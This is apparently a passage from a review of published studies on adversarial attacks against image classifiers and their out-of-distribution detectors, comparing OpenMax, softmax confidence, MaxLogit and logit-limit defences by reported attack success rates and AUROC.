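An attacker can fool an ordinary classifier just by making one wrong logit the largest. Bendale and Boult argued that OpenMax makes this harder, because an image accepted as a hammerhead must also have plausible scores for the 999 other ImageNet classes.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested this argument on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with either softmax or OpenMax as its last step. They started from eight ordinary photographs and four unrecognisable images, and tried to make the network assign each one to every other class in turn. When the attack aimed only for a high logit in the target class and low logits elsewhere, it succeeded in at least 99% of attempts against softmax and 65% to 91% against OpenMax, depending on the starting image.

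The advantage disappeared when the attack aimed for the target class's average logit vector, which OpenMax uses as its reference. The attack then succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts, about as often as the same attack on softmax. The altered photographs still looked almost identical to the originals. An attacker can probably match all 1,000 logits with such small changes because a 224 × 224 image has about 150,000 colour values to adjust.

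An attempt counted as successful once the target class had the highest probability, even if that probability was low, so a confidence threshold might have stopped some of these images. Still, the 999 other scores help only if the attacker ignores them. Boult helped develop OpenMax, which makes the negative result more convincing.

Some attacks produce unusually large logits that softmax scores don't reveal. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) studied "over-optimised" images, for which the attack continues after the top probability has reached 1. A ResNet-50 labelled three such images "radio", with top logits of roughly 100, 500 and 4,000. Among genuine images in the ImageNet validation set, the highest logit was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23. The softmax probability was 1 for all three altered images, so it couldn't show how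 extreme they were.

MaxLogit would do no better, because it would rank all three as more familiar than any real photograph. Detecting them requires an upper limit on the logit as well as a lower one. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* sets such an upper limit for each class from the spread of logits on correctly classified training images. With the limit set at a typical threshold for extreme outliers, this method wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images.

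The paper's limits were loose enough not to flag any genuine image, and it estimates that they cover 26% of the attack space for handwritten digits and 75% to 89% for ImageNet. These percentages describe the range of logits an attack can reach, not the share of attacks a detector would catch. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who knows about the limit can stay below it, and recommends the check only as a first line of defence that takes little computation.

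Ozbulak and colleagues also made images that raise two logits together. One image had top logits of about 523 and 522 but a softmax confidence of only 0.57. They present this as a case where softmax makes a strong attack look weak. But the low confidence helps a detector, since MSP would probably reject the image while MaxLogit would accept it.

In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) directly attacked MaxLogit on a Tiny ImageNet network with 20 known and 180 unknown classes. Without an attack, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 83%. Raising the scores of unknown images reduced this to 12% with a single step and 1% with repeated steps. Lowering the scores of familiar images reduced it to 34% and 6%, respectively. These results support Dietterich and Guyer's prediction that an attacker could hide a new object by raising one logit.

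Those attacks assume that the attacker knows which images are familiar. When Enevoldsen and colleagues raised the scores of all the images, both familiar and unknown, the ranking stayed largely intact because both groups rose together. Lowering all the scores disrupted the ranking much more, since familiar images tended to lose more than unknown ones. They tested only one network design and one dataset, and they leave open whether MSP would behave the same way.

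Softmax confidence is vulnerable too. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and altered unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255 of the brightness range per colour value. MSP's AUROC fell from 94.3% to 27.5%. A CLIP detector without softmax, which scores an image by its highest similarity to a known label minus its highest similarity to an outside label, fell from 94.7% to below 10%. Even the most robust score, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, fell from 97.1% to 71.8%. Fort didn't test MaxLogit, so we can't tell from the two studies whether MaxLogit is easier or harder to fool than MSP.
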